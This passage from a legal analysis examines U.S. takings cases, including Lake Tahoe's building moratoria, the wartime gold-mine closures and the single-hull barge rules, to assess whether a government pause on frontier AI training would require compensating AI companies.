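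Two California cases show how hard it can be to prove a nuisance when the danger is uncertain. In *Monks v. City of Rancho Palos Verdes* (2008), the city had stopped owners from building on 16 vacant lots near recent landslides. Experts disagreed about whether the ground was stable, and the court held that the city failed to prove its nuisance defense. In *Brost v. City of Santa Barbara* (2015), the city would not let owners rebuild houses that had burned down in an active landslide area. The city lost partly because it allowed the owners of surviving houses to stay and make repairs. Brown and Merriam suggest that courts will demand concrete evidence of actual harm before accepting the defense.

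That would be a serious obstacle for an AI pause. Experts disagree about the danger of frontier training, and much of the feared harm has not yet happened. The comparison with *Brost* would be weaker, since a government could let companies keep running existing models and argue that only new, more capable ones were dangerous. It would still have to explain why the last permitted model was safe enough and the next one was not.

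Courts have in some respects made the exception broader than Scalia's examples suggest. According to Brown and Merriam, judges seem to have accepted that legislatures can define nuisances by statute, although owners have still won when a statute also stopped much lawful activity. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Looking Back on Lucas* cites legal scholar Michael Blumm's finding that courts now recognize an "expansive list" of background principles. The list includes the public trust doctrine, which limits private rights over navigable waters, and the federal government's paramount authority over those waters.

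SCELP's *McQueen Takings Case* describes a later case that South Carolina won. Sam McQueen bought two coastal lots in the 1960s and left them empty while they washed away into marsh and mud flats. The state refused him a permit to build bulkheads, and in 2003 its supreme court found no taking because such tidal land falls under the public trust. But these doctrines rest on centuries of law about water, and computing has no comparable body of law. The government's best argument for an AI pause would probably be that extreme danger to the public has always been a nuisance, and the outcome would depend on its evidence of that danger.

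### Property other than land

Scalia also discussed personal property, which includes movable goods, though he did not need to because Lucas owned land. He wrote that because states have traditionally had a high degree of control over commercial dealings, an owner of such property ought to know that "new regulation might even render his property economically worthless." He added that this was true "at least" when the property's only productive use was to be sold or manufactured for sale.

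Scalia cited *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), in which dealers in Native American artifacts challenged a federal ban on selling eagle feathers, including feathers obtained lawfully before the birds were protected. The Court found no taking, even though the ban prevented the most profitable use of the artifacts. Owners could still keep them, give them away, leave them to heirs or charge people to see them. *Andrus* is weaker support than Scalia's citation implies, because the owners had not lost every use. It also concerned goods for sale, whereas AI companies mostly buy chips to use them.

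Appeals courts have since disagreed about whether the total-loss rule can apply to personal property. In 2018 the Third Circuit did not limit the rule to land when it upheld New Jersey's ban on large-capacity gun magazines. It asked whether owners had lost all beneficial use of their magazines and found that they had not, since they could modify them to hold fewer rounds. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a First Circuit case about cigarette ingredients, the lead opinion used the *Penn Central* test instead.

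The Fourth Circuit went further in 2020. Maryland had made it a crime to own bump stocks, devices that let a semiautomatic rifle fire much faster, and offered their owners no compensation. As Inverse Condemnation's *CA4 No Taking When Maryland Outlawed Rapid Fire Trigger Activators* (2020) reports, the court found no taking because governments have always had a high degree of control over personal property. One judge dissented. Maryland Shall Issue, on the owners' side, then asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. Its *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2020) relied on *Horne* (2015), the raisin case, in which the Court had treated land and personal property "alike" when the government appropriates them directly. In its *Brief in Opposition* (2021), Maryland denied that the appeals courts were split in a way the justices needed to resolve. The Supreme Court declined the case, as The Volokh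 Conspiracy's *SCOTUS Denies Cert in Maryland Shall Issue v. Hogan* noted, but such a refusal sets no precedent, so the question remains open.

A different bump-stock case matters more for a federal pause, because it came from the Federal Circuit. The federal firearms agency had allowed bump stocks for years before it decided that they were machine guns and required owners to surrender or destroy them. In 2021 the Federal Circuit rejected the owners' takings claim. It reasoned that federal law had banned machine guns long before anyone bought a bump stock, so the owners' title had always been subject to that ban. The *McCutchen Cert Petition* (2022) argued that this stretched the exception in *Lucas* too far. The Supreme Court declined to hear that case as well, but held in a 2024 case that bump stocks were not machine guns under the statute. That ruling undercuts the Federal Circuit's conclusion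 about bump stocks more than its method. A court using the same method in an AI case would ask whether federal law already allowed the government to forbid that use of the equipment when the company bought it.

### How rarely the claim succeeds

Brown and Merriam searched for every state and federal decision that had cited *Lucas* up to March 2017 and identified more than 1,700. Courts had found a total taking in only 28 of them, or 1.6 percent. That percentage understates the chances of an owner with a serious claim, since courts often cite *Lucas* without having to decide whether a loss was total. But one of the 28 wins was still on appeal, and the Federal Circuit later reversed it.

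In four of the wins, officials had temporarily closed properties under nuisance statutes, and the courts found total takings. Companies facing a pause might cite these cases, but all four came before *Tahoe-Sierra*, the Lake Tahoe case, and Brown and Merriam think they now have little value as precedent.

Many of the other owners won because the property in dispute was small or separate enough for the restriction to cover nearly all of it. Stevens had predicted that investors would divide their property rights to achieve this. Brown and Merriam found no sign that the winners had done so, but they advise owners to keep a property economically separate from their other holdings, and courts have accepted such arrangements when there was a real business reason for them. A company that owned only a data center would therefore be closer to a total loss than a large technology company that owned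 the same building.

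## Tahoe-Sierra: the 32-month building freeze at Lake Tahoe

*First English* established that the government must still pay for a taking even if it later lifts the restriction. But in *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court ruled that a temporary ban on building is not automatically a taking, even if the owner has no economic use of the land while the ban lasts. A company challenging an AI pause would therefore have to show that the pause was a taking before it could use *First English* to claim compensation.

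### The flooded campground

The U.S. Supreme Court's *First English Evangelical Lutheran Church of Glendale v. County of Los Angeles* (1987) concerned Lutherglen, a 21-acre church campground in a canyon in the Angeles National Forest. In July 1977 a fire burned the vegetation off about 3,860 acres of hills upstream. The following February a storm dropped 11 inches of rain there, and the flood destroyed the camp's buildings. In January 1979 Los Angeles County adopted an interim ordinance that banned building or rebuilding on the flat land along the creek. The church sued about a month later, alleging that it had lost all use of Lutherglen.

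Under California law, the church could not collect anything for the period before it won. It first had to persuade a court that the ordinance was excessive, and the county would then owe compensation only if it chose to keep the ordinance. The Supreme Court rejected this rule 6–3. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that temporary takings that deny an owner all use of land are "not different in kind from permanent takings." A government that loses such a case can amend the regulation, withdraw it or buy the property, but it must pay for the time already passed.

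The Court had only assumed that there was a taking, and it sent the case back to California for a decision on that point. The church lost in the California Court of Appeal, which gave two independent reasons in *First English Evangelical Lutheran Church v. County of Los Angeles* (1989). The first was safety, since the flood had drowned 10 people and the court ranked preserving life above every other interest that regulation serves. It added that the church had not lost all use of the land, since campers could still pitch tents, cook meals and play games there, and the ordinance did not cover eight of the 21 acres. The second reason was that the county had imposed a reasonable moratorium while it studied which buildings would be safe. The interim ordinance lasted 31 months, until a permanent one replaced it in August 1981.

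A government defending an AI pause would want to cite the passage on safety, but the reasoning about moratoria has held up better. The California court relied partly on a test that the Supreme Court later discarded in *Lingle*, and *Lucas* made it harder to defend a total loss just by pointing to a public danger. But the California court's view that an interim ban needs to be reasonable in "purpose, duration or scope" is close to what the Supreme Court later said about Lake Tahoe.

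### The threat to the lake and the two moratoria

Lake Tahoe, on the border between California and Nevada, is unusually clear because its water has historically contained little of the nitrogen and phosphorus that feed algae. That began to change in the 1950s and 1960s, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). Rain runs off roofs and pavement instead of soaking into the ground, and the runoff carries nutrients into the lake. The trial judge found that the lake would turn green if this continued, and that it might need more than 700 years to recover, if it ever did.

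The two states had set up the Tahoe Regional Planning Agency in the late 1960s, with the approval of Congress. In 1972 the agency limited the share of each parcel that owners could cover, from 1 percent in the most fragile districts to 30 percent in the least fragile, but it allowed so many exceptions that house building continued. In 1980 the states gave the agency new instructions, with 18 months to set environmental standards and another year to write a regional plan that met them.

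The agency soon realized it would miss these deadlines, and it imposed the first of two moratoria. Ordinance 81-5, which took effect on August 24, 1981, stopped new houses near streams in both states and on other sensitive, mostly steep land in California. Two years later the plan still wasn't ready, so the agency adopted Resolution 83-21, which suspended all project approvals until it finished the plan in April 1984. Together, the moratoria stopped building for 32 months near streams and on other sensitive land in California, and for eight months on the remaining sensitive land in Nevada.

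Even then, few of these owners could build. California thought the new plan was too weak and sued the day the agency adopted it. A federal court blocked the plan, and the agency adopted a revised version in 1987. Both the court's order and the 1987 plan barred new construction on sensitive land.

### The claim the owners gave up

About 400 owners of vacant lots sued, together with an association of some 2,000 property owners. The 400 had bought their lots before the 1980 changes, most of them intending to build a family home "at a time of their choosing."

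The trial judge applied both tests for regulatory takings and got opposite answers. The owners lost under *Penn Central*. The moratoria were temporary, and people in the area waited an average of 25 years between buying a lot and building on it. No owner had offered evidence of how much value a particular lot had lost. The judge also thought the owners had had plenty of time to build, since almost everyone in the area knew by the late 1970s that a crackdown was coming.

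The owners won under *Lucas*. The judge found that they had no economically viable use of the land while the moratoria lasted, and he treated that as a total taking even though the lots still had a market value. The U.S. Forest Service bought 215 of them in California during the first moratorium at an average price of more than $19,000.

The agency appealed. The owners told the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, that they were not making a claim under *Penn Central*. They brought only a facial challenge, arguing that the agency had taken everyone's land just by enacting the moratoria, whatever any one owner's circumstances. Their case therefore depended on the total-loss rule, and the Ninth Circuit held that it did not apply. Five judges dissented when the court refused to rehear the case. Eagle (2001), in *Development Moratoria, First English Principles, and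 Regulatory Takings*, questioned how a deliberate temporary denial of all use could fail to be a "temporary taking."

Wright and Laughner (2002), in *Shaken, Not Stirred*, argue that the owners might have won at trial if they had proved their individual losses and also counted the years after 1984. The article quotes the Supreme Court's remark that some owners "might have prevailed" under balancing if they had challenged the moratoria as applied to their own lots. Counting more years would probably have helped less than proving individual losses, because the trial judge had considered a six-year period and still concluded that the average buyer could not reasonably have expected to build within it.

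### Why time counts as part of the property

The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the agency in April 2002. Justice John Paul Stevens, who had dissented in *First English* and *Lucas*, wrote the majority opinion.

He began by narrowing those two cases. *First English* dealt with what the government owes once a court has found a taking, so it did not help the owners prove one. In *Lucas*, the ban was "unconditional and permanent" when the case went to trial, and it had destroyed all of the land's value. The owners at Lake Tahoe could fit within *Lucas* only by treating the 32 months as a separate piece of property that the agency had taken in full.

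Stevens thought this argument circular because the owners were using the regulation to define the property and then complaining that the regulation covered all of it. By the same reasoning, any delay could count as a total taking, even a three-week wait for a building permit.

Instead, Stevens extended the parcel-as-a-whole rule from space to time. A court has to consider both the land's physical boundaries and the duration of the right to it. A tenant may have that right for ten years, while an outright owner's right has no end date. Just as Penn Central could not treat the air above its station as a separate property, the Tahoe owners could not treat 32 months of their ownership as one. Stevens also reasoned that a temporary ban could not make outright ownership worthless, because the land "will recover value as soon as the prohibition is lifted."

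Although *Lucas* did not decide the case, the Court could still have adopted a new rule for temporary bans. Stevens gave practical reasons for refusing. If governments had to pay for every temporary loss of use, they would owe money for ordinary delays over permits and zoning changes. Officials who had to pay during a moratorium might rush their plans or skip the moratorium. Without one, owners would hurry to build before the new rules arrived, which a moratorium is meant to prevent. Local governments that halt data-center construction while they write permanent rules rely on the same reasoning.

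Stevens also thought a temporary ban on development was less likely to single out individual owners unfairly. He objected that, under the owners' position, someone who lost all use of a property for a few days would automatically be paid, while someone who permanently lost 95 percent of its use would have to go through the balancing test.

He also declined to hold that a moratorium can never be a taking. The answer, he wrote, is "neither 'yes, always' nor 'no, never,'" and a court applying *Penn Central* should treat the length of the ban as one important factor. The Tahoe owners had abandoned their argument under that test, so they received no compensation.

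### Thirty-two months in 25 years

Owners waited an average of 25 years before building, so the 32-month freeze equaled about 10.7 percent of the average wait. The full six years that the trial judge considered would equal 24 percent.

Individual losses differed widely from the average, though. Someone who meant to retire to the lake in 2000 may have lost almost nothing, while someone with plans and a builder ready in August 1981 lost the full 32 months. If owners typically waited 25 years and the market was steady, about 16 of the 400 would have become ready to build each year, or roughly 43 over the whole freeze. These people had the best claims, but a court could not consider them separately in a facial challenge.

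Even they would probably have lost much less than the full value of their lots. Suppose building on a lot would earn its owner $100,000, and the moratorium delayed that gain by 32 months. At an interest rate of 5 percent a year, the delayed gain would be worth about $87,800 at the start of the freeze, a loss of 12 percent. At 10 percent, it would be worth about $77,600, a loss of 22 percent. Owners had failed to win compensation for much larger losses in the cases Brennan cited in *Penn Central*.

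At oral argument, Justice Stephen Breyer asked why the public should pay if a moratorium reduced the value of land by only 5 or 10 percent. The owners' lawyer, Michael Berger, who had also represented the church in *First English*, answered that the issue was the total loss of the ability to use the property, not the fall in its value (quoted in Saucier, *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency*, 2003). Breyer's view prevailed. But the calculation holds only if the property is as useful after the ban as before it, which is more likely for a vacant lot than for a computer chip that newer chips will soon surpass.

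### The dissents

Rehnquist dissented, joined by Justices Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas. He would have counted the freeze as lasting nearly six years, from 1981 to 1987. A court order barred the owners from building after April 1984, but the court issued it because the agency's plan violated the agency's own environmental standards and the compact it administered. Rehnquist therefore considered the agency responsible for the whole period. The majority replied that the Supreme Court had not agreed to review that question.

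He then compared the freeze to a lease. During the Second World War the government had taken over leases on private property for military purposes and conceded that it owed compensation. If the Tahoe agency had leased the lots for six years and left them empty, it would have had to pay rent, but it got the same result without paying by banning construction.

Rehnquist also doubted that courts could tell temporary bans from permanent ones. The "permanent" ban in *Lucas* had lasted less than two years before South Carolina amended it, whereas the "temporary" one at Lake Tahoe had lasted almost six. He worried that governments would avoid paying owners by calling their bans temporary. He thought the Court could exempt ordinary permit delays without exempting long freezes, because owners have always held land subject to such delays. He treated those delays as one of the background principles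 that *Lucas* had recognized.

In a separate opinion joined by Scalia, Thomas wrote that the promise that their land would eventually recover its value was little comfort to the owners, quoting the economist John Maynard Keynes's line that "in the long run we are all dead." He thought future value should affect how much the government pays, but not whether it has taken the property.

The lease comparison is the dissenters' best argument about the owners' actual losses, but an example Saucier adapts from an earlier article shows where it is weaker. If the government stores its goods in a farmer's potato house for four years, the farmer can't use the building, keep others out or sell it. A farmer under a development moratorium can still exclude strangers and sell the land. That difference matters a good deal on a working farm, but less to the owner of an empty lot who only wanted to build a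 house. Stevens answered that even a minor restriction can seem like a seizure to the owner, so the resemblance alone could not justify automatic payment. He relied on the Court's view that seizing property and regulating it are different kinds of act. Rehnquist thought that difference disappeared when an owner lost all use.

Stevens made a stronger point when he asked why the limit should be six years, and not 10 days, 10 months or 10 years. Rehnquist pointed to state laws that cap the length of moratoria. Those caps ranged from six months in Colorado to three years in Michigan, so they could not provide a single national rule. But 32 months was unusually long by comparison. Of the ten states whose time limits Stevens listed, only Michigan allowed a moratorium of that length.

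The majority's assurance that land recovers its value was also weaker in this case than in theory, because many of the Tahoe lots stayed unbuildable under the court order and then under the 1987 plan. Stevens could leave out those restrictions because they were not before the Court, but an owner whose land goes from one ban to the next does not get the recovery he described.

### Questions the Court left open

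Stevens acknowledged that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve "special skepticism." But he would not make one year the limit, because the trial judge had found that the agency reasonably needed 32 months to write its plan. Lower courts had already upheld several longer bans, including a 30-month ban on development within Petroglyph National Monument in New Mexico and a two-year moratorium in Woodbury, Minnesota, that left the owner with no economically viable use of the land. After *Tahoe-Sierra*, a government that imposes a long moratorium should expect to explain why it needs the time.

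The Court did not decide what happens when officials act in bad faith, for example by stalling so that they never have to make a final decision. The trial judge had found that the Tahoe agency did its honest best. Wright and Laughner would have used bad faith to reconcile the two main cases. They would apply *First English* when a government imposes a rule that it ought to know is a taking and then withdraws it to escape payment, but not when a government announces a short ban to prevent serious harm. This would be a sensible way to discourage abuse, but the Court did not adopt it. Wright and Laughner also admit that motives may be irrelevant to a takings claim, since an owner who can't build loses the same amount whether or not the officials are honest.

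The Court also did not consider rolling moratoria, in which a government keeps renewing short bans until they amount to a long one. The owners raised the issue when they asked for review, but the Court declined to take it up. The owners had some factual basis for raising it, since Resolution 83-21 was supposed to last only 90 days and the agency then renewed it.

Indefinite bans are harder to classify. Neither Tahoe moratorium turned out to have a fixed end date, since each was to last until the agency adopted a plan. The trial judge thought this set them apart from truly temporary measures, but the Supreme Court treated them as temporary. A ban can therefore count as temporary even if it ends with an event instead of on a date, at least when officials are working toward that event. An order that halted frontier training until an agency finished writing safety standards would be similar,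 provided the agency was really writing them. If the order applied until further notice and nobody was working on permanent rules, a company could argue more plausibly that the ban was permanent.

Drawing on the case, Saucier advises officials to set a definite and limited period, base the moratorium on real data or a measurable danger to health and safety, and leave owners some economic use of their property. The Court did not require all of this, but a government that followed the advice would be better placed under a balancing test.

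### Extraordinary delay

After *Tahoe-Sierra*, the Federal Circuit continued to treat permit delays separately from moratoria. Under its rule, an owner waiting for a permit has no takings claim unless the delay is extraordinary, which is a high threshold. Stevens had cited a claims court decision that a 16-month delay in granting a permit was not a temporary taking. In *Wyatt v. United States* (2001), a dispute over coal mining, the Federal Circuit wrote that it would rarely find an extraordinary delay to be a taking unless officials had acted in bad faith.

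In *Boise Cascade Corp. v. United States* (2002), a timber company sought payment for a period when it could not log part of its land because of spotted owls. It lost because the government had never denied it a permit. According to Saucier, the court considered *Tahoe-Sierra* the starting point for cases about temporary moratoria, but not for cases in which the owner sued too early.

In *Bass Enterprises Production Co. v. United States* (2004), the Federal Circuit affirmed that a 45-month delay, more than a year longer than the Tahoe moratoria, was not a temporary taking. Bass held oil and gas leases at the site of a federal nuclear-waste repository in New Mexico, and the government held up its drilling permits while it assessed whether drilling would be safe. The trial court at first found a temporary taking, but after *Tahoe-Sierra* it reconsidered the claim under *Penn Central* and ruled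 for the government. This may be the most useful of the delay cases for a government defending an AI pause, because Federal Circuit precedent would apply and the delay was a precaution against a danger that had not yet caused any harm.

### Temporary floods

Owners did better in a case about flooding. From 1993 to 2000, the Army Corps of Engineers repeatedly flooded a state-owned forest in Arkansas during the growing season by releasing water from a dam, which destroyed or damaged more than 18 million board feet of timber. The Court of Federal Claims awarded the state's Game and Fish Commission $5.7 million, but the Federal Circuit reversed, holding that flooding is a taking only if it is permanent or bound to recur.

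In *Arkansas Game and Fish Commission v. United States* (2012), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that rule 8–0. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that temporary flooding gets no automatic exemption from the Takings Clause, but she didn't make it an automatic taking either. She predicted that the decision would bring "no deluge of takings liability." According to the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court Rules Temporary Flooding May Be a Taking*, she told courts to consider how long the invasion lasted, how far the government intended or could have foreseen it, the character of the land, and what the owner expected to do with it. ProgramBusiness' *Government May Have to Pay for Flooding* also lists the severity of the interference.

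The Supreme Court did not reinstate the award, as Denniston noted on SCOTUSblog, because the government still had other arguments to make. The Federal Circuit rejected those arguments in 2013 and upheld the $5.7 million award.

The Arkansas factors resemble those in *Penn Central*, but they apply to physical invasions. An AI company whose equipment the government neither entered nor used would still have to start from *Tahoe-Sierra*. It could cite the Arkansas case for the narrower point that a temporary government action can cause lasting loss, since the government had to pay for trees killed by temporary flooding. A company that could prove a similarly lasting loss from a temporary pause would have a good argument against Stevens's assumption that property regains its value once a ban ends.

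## Central Eureka: the wartime order that closed the gold mines

The Lake Tahoe owners had to wait to use vacant land. In October 1942 the federal government went further and closed working gold mines for almost 33 months. The Supreme Court did not require it to compensate the owners. The case is the closest precedent for a temporary federal halt to a lawful industry, although the government acted during a world war.

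### Order L-208

During the Second World War, the War Production Board, a federal agency, controlled scarce industrial supplies. Planners had realized early in 1941 that the country would run short of copper, other nonferrous metals and the machinery to mine them. They gave essential mines priority for new equipment and put gold mines last. By March 1942 the gold mines had only the machinery and supplies already on hand. Then the copper mines began to run short of skilled workers, as the draft and better wages elsewhere drew miners away, and the only reserve of skilled miners left was in the gold mines.

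On October 8, 1942, the board issued Order L-208, which required nonessential gold mines to begin closing at once, according to Justice Harold Burton's opinion for the U.S. Supreme Court in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958). Operators had to stop breaking new ore within seven days and stop all other work within 60, except the minimum needed to keep the buildings, machinery and tunnels safe and in repair. Small mines could keep operating at a limited rate, and a closed mine's mill or machine shop could still do priority war work. Owners could appeal on grounds of hardship, and the board made several exceptions.

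At first the order did not limit what owners did with their idle machinery. On November 19, 1942, the board amended it to bar anyone from selling or disposing of certain types of used mining equipment without permission. Each operator also had to submit an itemized list and mark what it was willing to sell or rent. From August 31, 1943, owners could sell without permission to buyers who held certain priority ratings. For about nine months before that, owners could neither mine gold with this equipment nor sell it without permission. The equipment still had some commercial use. A lower-court judge in the same dispute, *Central Eureka Mining Co. v. United States*, wrote that the company had leased some of its equipment to tungsten miners.

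The board revoked the order on June 30, 1945.

### Why the Court found no taking

The first mine owner to sue, in 1950, lost. A second group got further in 1952 by alleging in detail that closing the mines had no rational connection with the war effort. Congress then gave other owners another year to sue because many had missed the six-year deadline. In 1956 the Court of Claims held that six companies were entitled to compensation. It dismissed the claims of three others because they had not shown that they would have had enough supplies to keep operating without the order. The government estimated that it might owe $30 million to $60 million if the owners won.

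The U.S. Supreme Court reversed, with two justices dissenting. Justice Burton emphasized that the government had never occupied or used the mines, unlike the coal mines it had seized during the same war. It did not need the gold and only wanted the mines to stop using up equipment and labor. The owners argued that an express order to close had taken their right to operate, but Burton thought the wording made no difference, because a ban on using the scarce equipment would also have closed the mines. By the same reasoning, an AI pause would not be a taking merely because the government had banned the activity itself instead of rationing the chips.

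The owners also argued that saving equipment was a pretext. They said the board really wanted their miners and had no authority to make anyone change jobs. Burton agreed that freeing up labor was a dominating consideration but found nothing unlawful in that. The board had left miners free to choose where they worked, and it relied on the profit motive to get owners to sell their machinery. The number of miners who moved to copper and other nonferrous mines was "disappointingly small," but Burton considered whether officials had made a reasoned decision at the time. A government could use this part of the opinion to defend an AI pause that turned out to achieve little.

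Justice Felix Frankfurter dissented on a narrower ground. He thought the 1952 law might itself have given the owners a right to payment, and he wanted the Court of Claims to decide that before any court ruled on the constitutional question.

### Harlan's dissent

Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented, arguing that the government owed the owners compensation. He wrote that L-208 was the only order of the war that by its terms required a lawful and productive industry to shut down at severe economic cost. In his view, the owners had lost all beneficial use of their mines, and the government had acquired everything it wanted from them, which was idle mines and the miners they discharged. If officials had seized the mines and left them empty until 1945, the government would have had to pay. Harlan did not think compensation should depend on "the ceremonial step of planting the American flag"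 at the mine entrance.

Harlan's argument resembles Rehnquist's comparison of a building ban to a lease in the Lake Tahoe case, and it has the same problem. Every ban gives the government the inactivity it wanted, so this reasoning could turn a great many prohibitions into takings. It was most persuasive for the gold mines, because officials had closed them to supply workers to other businesses. An AI halt meant to free electricity or chips for military projects would be much closer to what Harlan described than a pause meant only to prevent danger, which would not move resources in that way.

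Harlan also objected that the board had singled out a small category of companies. The Court had relied on cases about wartime controls on rents and alcohol, but he replied that rent control was part of a nationwide system and that brewers and distillers had faced lighter burdens. Congress had given liquor sellers more than seven months to sell their stock, for instance, and had allowed exports after that. To avoid the same criticism, Congress could give AI companies time to finish training runs already in progress.

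### How much depended on the war

Part of Burton's opinion would also apply in peacetime. He cited *Mugler*, the Kansas brewery case, for the rule that an owner who loses the most profitable use of a property isn't necessarily entitled to payment. The distinction between closing a mine and taking possession of it doesn't depend on war either. In *Penn Central*, Brennan later cited the gold-mine case alongside several peacetime cases without limiting it to emergencies.

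But Burton also wrote that the Court had been reluctant to require payment for income lost to wartime regulation. He thought temporary economic restrictions were "insignificant when compared to the widespread uncompensated loss of life" that war demands. In 1942 the government was rationing supplies and drafting men into the military, so a mine owner could hardly claim that he alone was making a sacrifice. An AI company ordered to stop in peacetime could make that claim much more easily. Even if Congress declared AI an emergency, that wouldn't spread the cost of a pause across the population.

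The law has also changed since 1958. A mine is land, so an owner in the same position today would invoke the total-loss rule later adopted in *Lucas*. The government would answer with *Tahoe-Sierra*, and the claim would probably end up under the *Penn Central* test. The result might well be the same, but a court would need evidence of what each mine had lost, whereas Burton decided the case without calculating those losses.

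Burton also cited a case with a stronger claim of necessity. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled on the U.S. Army's destruction of oil terminals in Manila in December 1941. The Army told the oil companies on Christmas Day that it was requisitioning their terminals. Army engineers finished the demolition on December 31, as Japanese troops were entering the city. After the war the government paid for the fuel and transport equipment that the Army had used or destroyed, but not for the terminals.

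The companies lost 7–2, according to Oregon State University's *The Takings Clause*. Chief Justice Fred Vinson reasoned that the Army had destroyed the terminals to keep them from the enemy and had not taken them for its own use. He added that the companies would certainly have had no claim if the Army had destroyed the terminals after retreating. He wrote that the Fifth Amendment does not guarantee everyone compensation for "every ravage and burden of war." Justice William O. Douglas dissented, joined by Justice Hugo Black. Douglas saw no difference between property destroyed to help win a war and food requisitioned for the same purpose, and thought the public should pay for both.

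*Caltex* would give the government little support for an ordinary AI pause, because the terminals were hours from capture, while a pause would probably respond to a danger whose timing and likelihood were disputed. The case would help the government more if officials destroyed a company's model weights to stop an enemy from stealing them, but they would still need evidence that the theft was imminent.

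### Single-hull oil barges

Since the war, owners have more often sued over permanent safety and conservation rules than over temporary shutdowns. The example most relevant to AI hardware is the Federal Circuit's *Maritrans Inc. v. United States* (2003). After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska in 1989, Congress required tank vessels to have double hulls and set dates by which older single-hull vessels had to leave service. Maritrans, which carried oil by barge along the U.S. coast, claimed that Congress had taken 37 of its barges. The court ruled on eight:

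- Maritrans had sold five, for $2.2 million to $3.4 million each. That was nearly all they had originally cost.
- It had added second hulls to two, at about $14 million each.
- It had collected $7.8 million in insurance on one that was in a collision.

The government argued that personal property deserved less protection than land and that carrying oil in a single hull was a nuisance. The Federal Circuit rejected both arguments and held that the barges were property under the Takings Clause. It then applied the total-loss rule to them, as it would to land. That should encourage owners of AI chips, since other appeals courts are divided on whether the rule covers personal property.

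Maritrans still lost. It argued that each barge would be worthless after its retirement date, but the court refused to consider those years apart from the years when the barge had earned money. Under *Penn Central*, only the expectations factor favored Maritrans. The Coast Guard had proposed double hulls in 1980 and dropped the idea in 1982, so the company could reasonably have expected to use its barges for their full working lives. But the law had reduced their value by just 13.1 percent, applied to the whole industry, and addressed a risk that the barges created.

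The court held that running Maritrans's single-hull barges was not a nuisance, so the government could not defeat the claim on that ground. But it still counted the danger against Maritrans in the balancing, because even a carefully operated single-hull barge might be punctured in a collision. In an AI case, the government could therefore fail to prove that frontier training is a nuisance and still benefit from evidence that it is risky.

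A company's best answer might be *Yancey v. United States* (1990), which the court distinguished. During an outbreak of avian flu, a federal quarantine forced the Yancey family to sell their poultry for slaughter, even though the birds had tested healthy. They won compensation because their flock did not pose the risk that the quarantine was meant to remove. An AI developer that could show the same about its training runs would have a much better case than Maritrans had, although proving it would be hard.

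The court also held that Maritrans could pursue claims for seven more barges still in service. Congress had fixed their retirement dates in the statute and left officials no discretion, so the law shortened the barges' useful lives from 60 years to between five and 25 as soon as it passed. That reasoning makes it easier to sue early, but it may also start the six-year limit early. In the first gold-mine suit, the Court of Claims started the six years only when the board rescinded L-208, but a cautious AI company would count from the day the pause became law.

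### A ship barred from its fishery

In Maritrans's case, the court treated the barges themselves as the property. A year later, it looked instead at one particular use of a ship, and the owner lost a $37 million award.

The *Atlantic Star* was a freezer trawler 369 feet long that cost almost $40 million. Its owner bought the hull in 1996, when federal fishery officials were reporting record stocks of Atlantic mackerel and herring. The catch limit for mackerel in 1997 was 1.178 million metric tons, and commercial boats landed only 15,406. The ship received its federal permits that spring. But other people in the fishery worried about its size, and in November 1997 Congress added a provision to a spending bill that canceled the permits and barred new ones. The provision affected no other vessel at the time. The owner tried fishing in the Baltic Sea and then off Mauritania, made no profit in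 either place, and sold the ship in July 1999.

The Court of Federal Claims found that all three *Penn Central* factors favored the owner. The investment had been reasonable, the ship had no commercially viable use left, and Congress had acted retroactively against a single company. The court awarded $37,275,952.67 for a temporary taking of about 20 months.

In *American Pelagic Fishing Company, L.P. v. United States* (2004), the Federal Circuit reversed without weighing any of the factors. It agreed that the company had a property interest in the ship but found that the government had not taken the ship. The permits were not property, because the company could not transfer them, they gave no exclusive right to fish, and the government could revoke them. Owning the vessel did not include a right to fish in federal waters either. Congress had asserted control over fishing out to 200 nautical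 miles in a 1976 law, two decades before the hull was bought, so the company's fishing had always depended on permission. The Federal Circuit later relied on this decision when it held that other federal fishing licenses were revocable privileges.

The result is harsh, since Congress encouraged nobody else to bear the loss and the owner had bought the ship when officials were saying that the industry needed larger vessels. It also shows that a claim can depend on how a court describes the property. Maritrans needed access to federal waters too, and the government had argued that Maritrans had no right to use them. The Federal Circuit distinguished that case by explaining that it had recognized property in the barges, not in their use on those waters. A court that described an AI company's property as its chips would go on to consider the company's losses, but the claim might fail before that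 point if the court described the property as a right to conduct frontier training.

The order of events would matter, as it did in the federal bump-stock case. A company that bought its equipment before any law required permission for frontier training would be in a different position from the owner of the *Atlantic Star*. Congress could strengthen the government's position on later purchases by creating a licensing system before imposing a pause, provided the licenses were revocable and could not be sold.

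### Car dealers and the value of a lost contract

The Federal Circuit said more about the order of events in *A & D Auto Sales, Inc. v. United States* (2014), a case about car dealerships. General Motors and Chrysler needed federal loans to survive the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009. Treasury officials thought both companies had too many dealers and urged them to cut the number faster by using bankruptcy to end franchise contracts. Chrysler ended 789 of these contracts. Former dealers of both companies sued, alleging that the government had taken their franchises by making the cuts a condition of its aid.

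The government argued that the dealers had always been exposed to this loss, because bankruptcy law had allowed companies to reject such contracts since before the dealers signed them. The Federal Circuit disagreed, because the contracts were property and the dealers were challenging the loan conditions, which came later. The court wrote that a restriction enacted after an owner acquires property cannot be a limit built into the title. An AI company would want to quote that sentence against any claim that its ownership had always been subject to a new federal pause.

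The decision also bears on suppliers and customers who would lose business during a pause. The court discussed a First World War-era case in which the government requisitioned a steelmaker's entire output. A buyer with a contract for some of that steel received no compensation, because its loss was only a consequence of what the government had done to the steelmaker. The dealers could avoid this rule if they proved that officials had meant to end their franchises. A company that sells cooling equipment to AI data centers would struggle to prove a similar intent.

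The dealers had not adequately alleged that their franchises would have been worth anything without the government's involvement, but the court allowed them to amend their complaints. After a full trial, the Court of Federal Claims ruled against the Chrysler dealers in 2019, and the Federal Circuit affirmed in 2020. The dealers had lost existing businesses, but they could not prove that the government had left them worse off, because without federal money Chrysler would have gone into liquidation and a bankruptcy trustee would have rejected every franchise contract.

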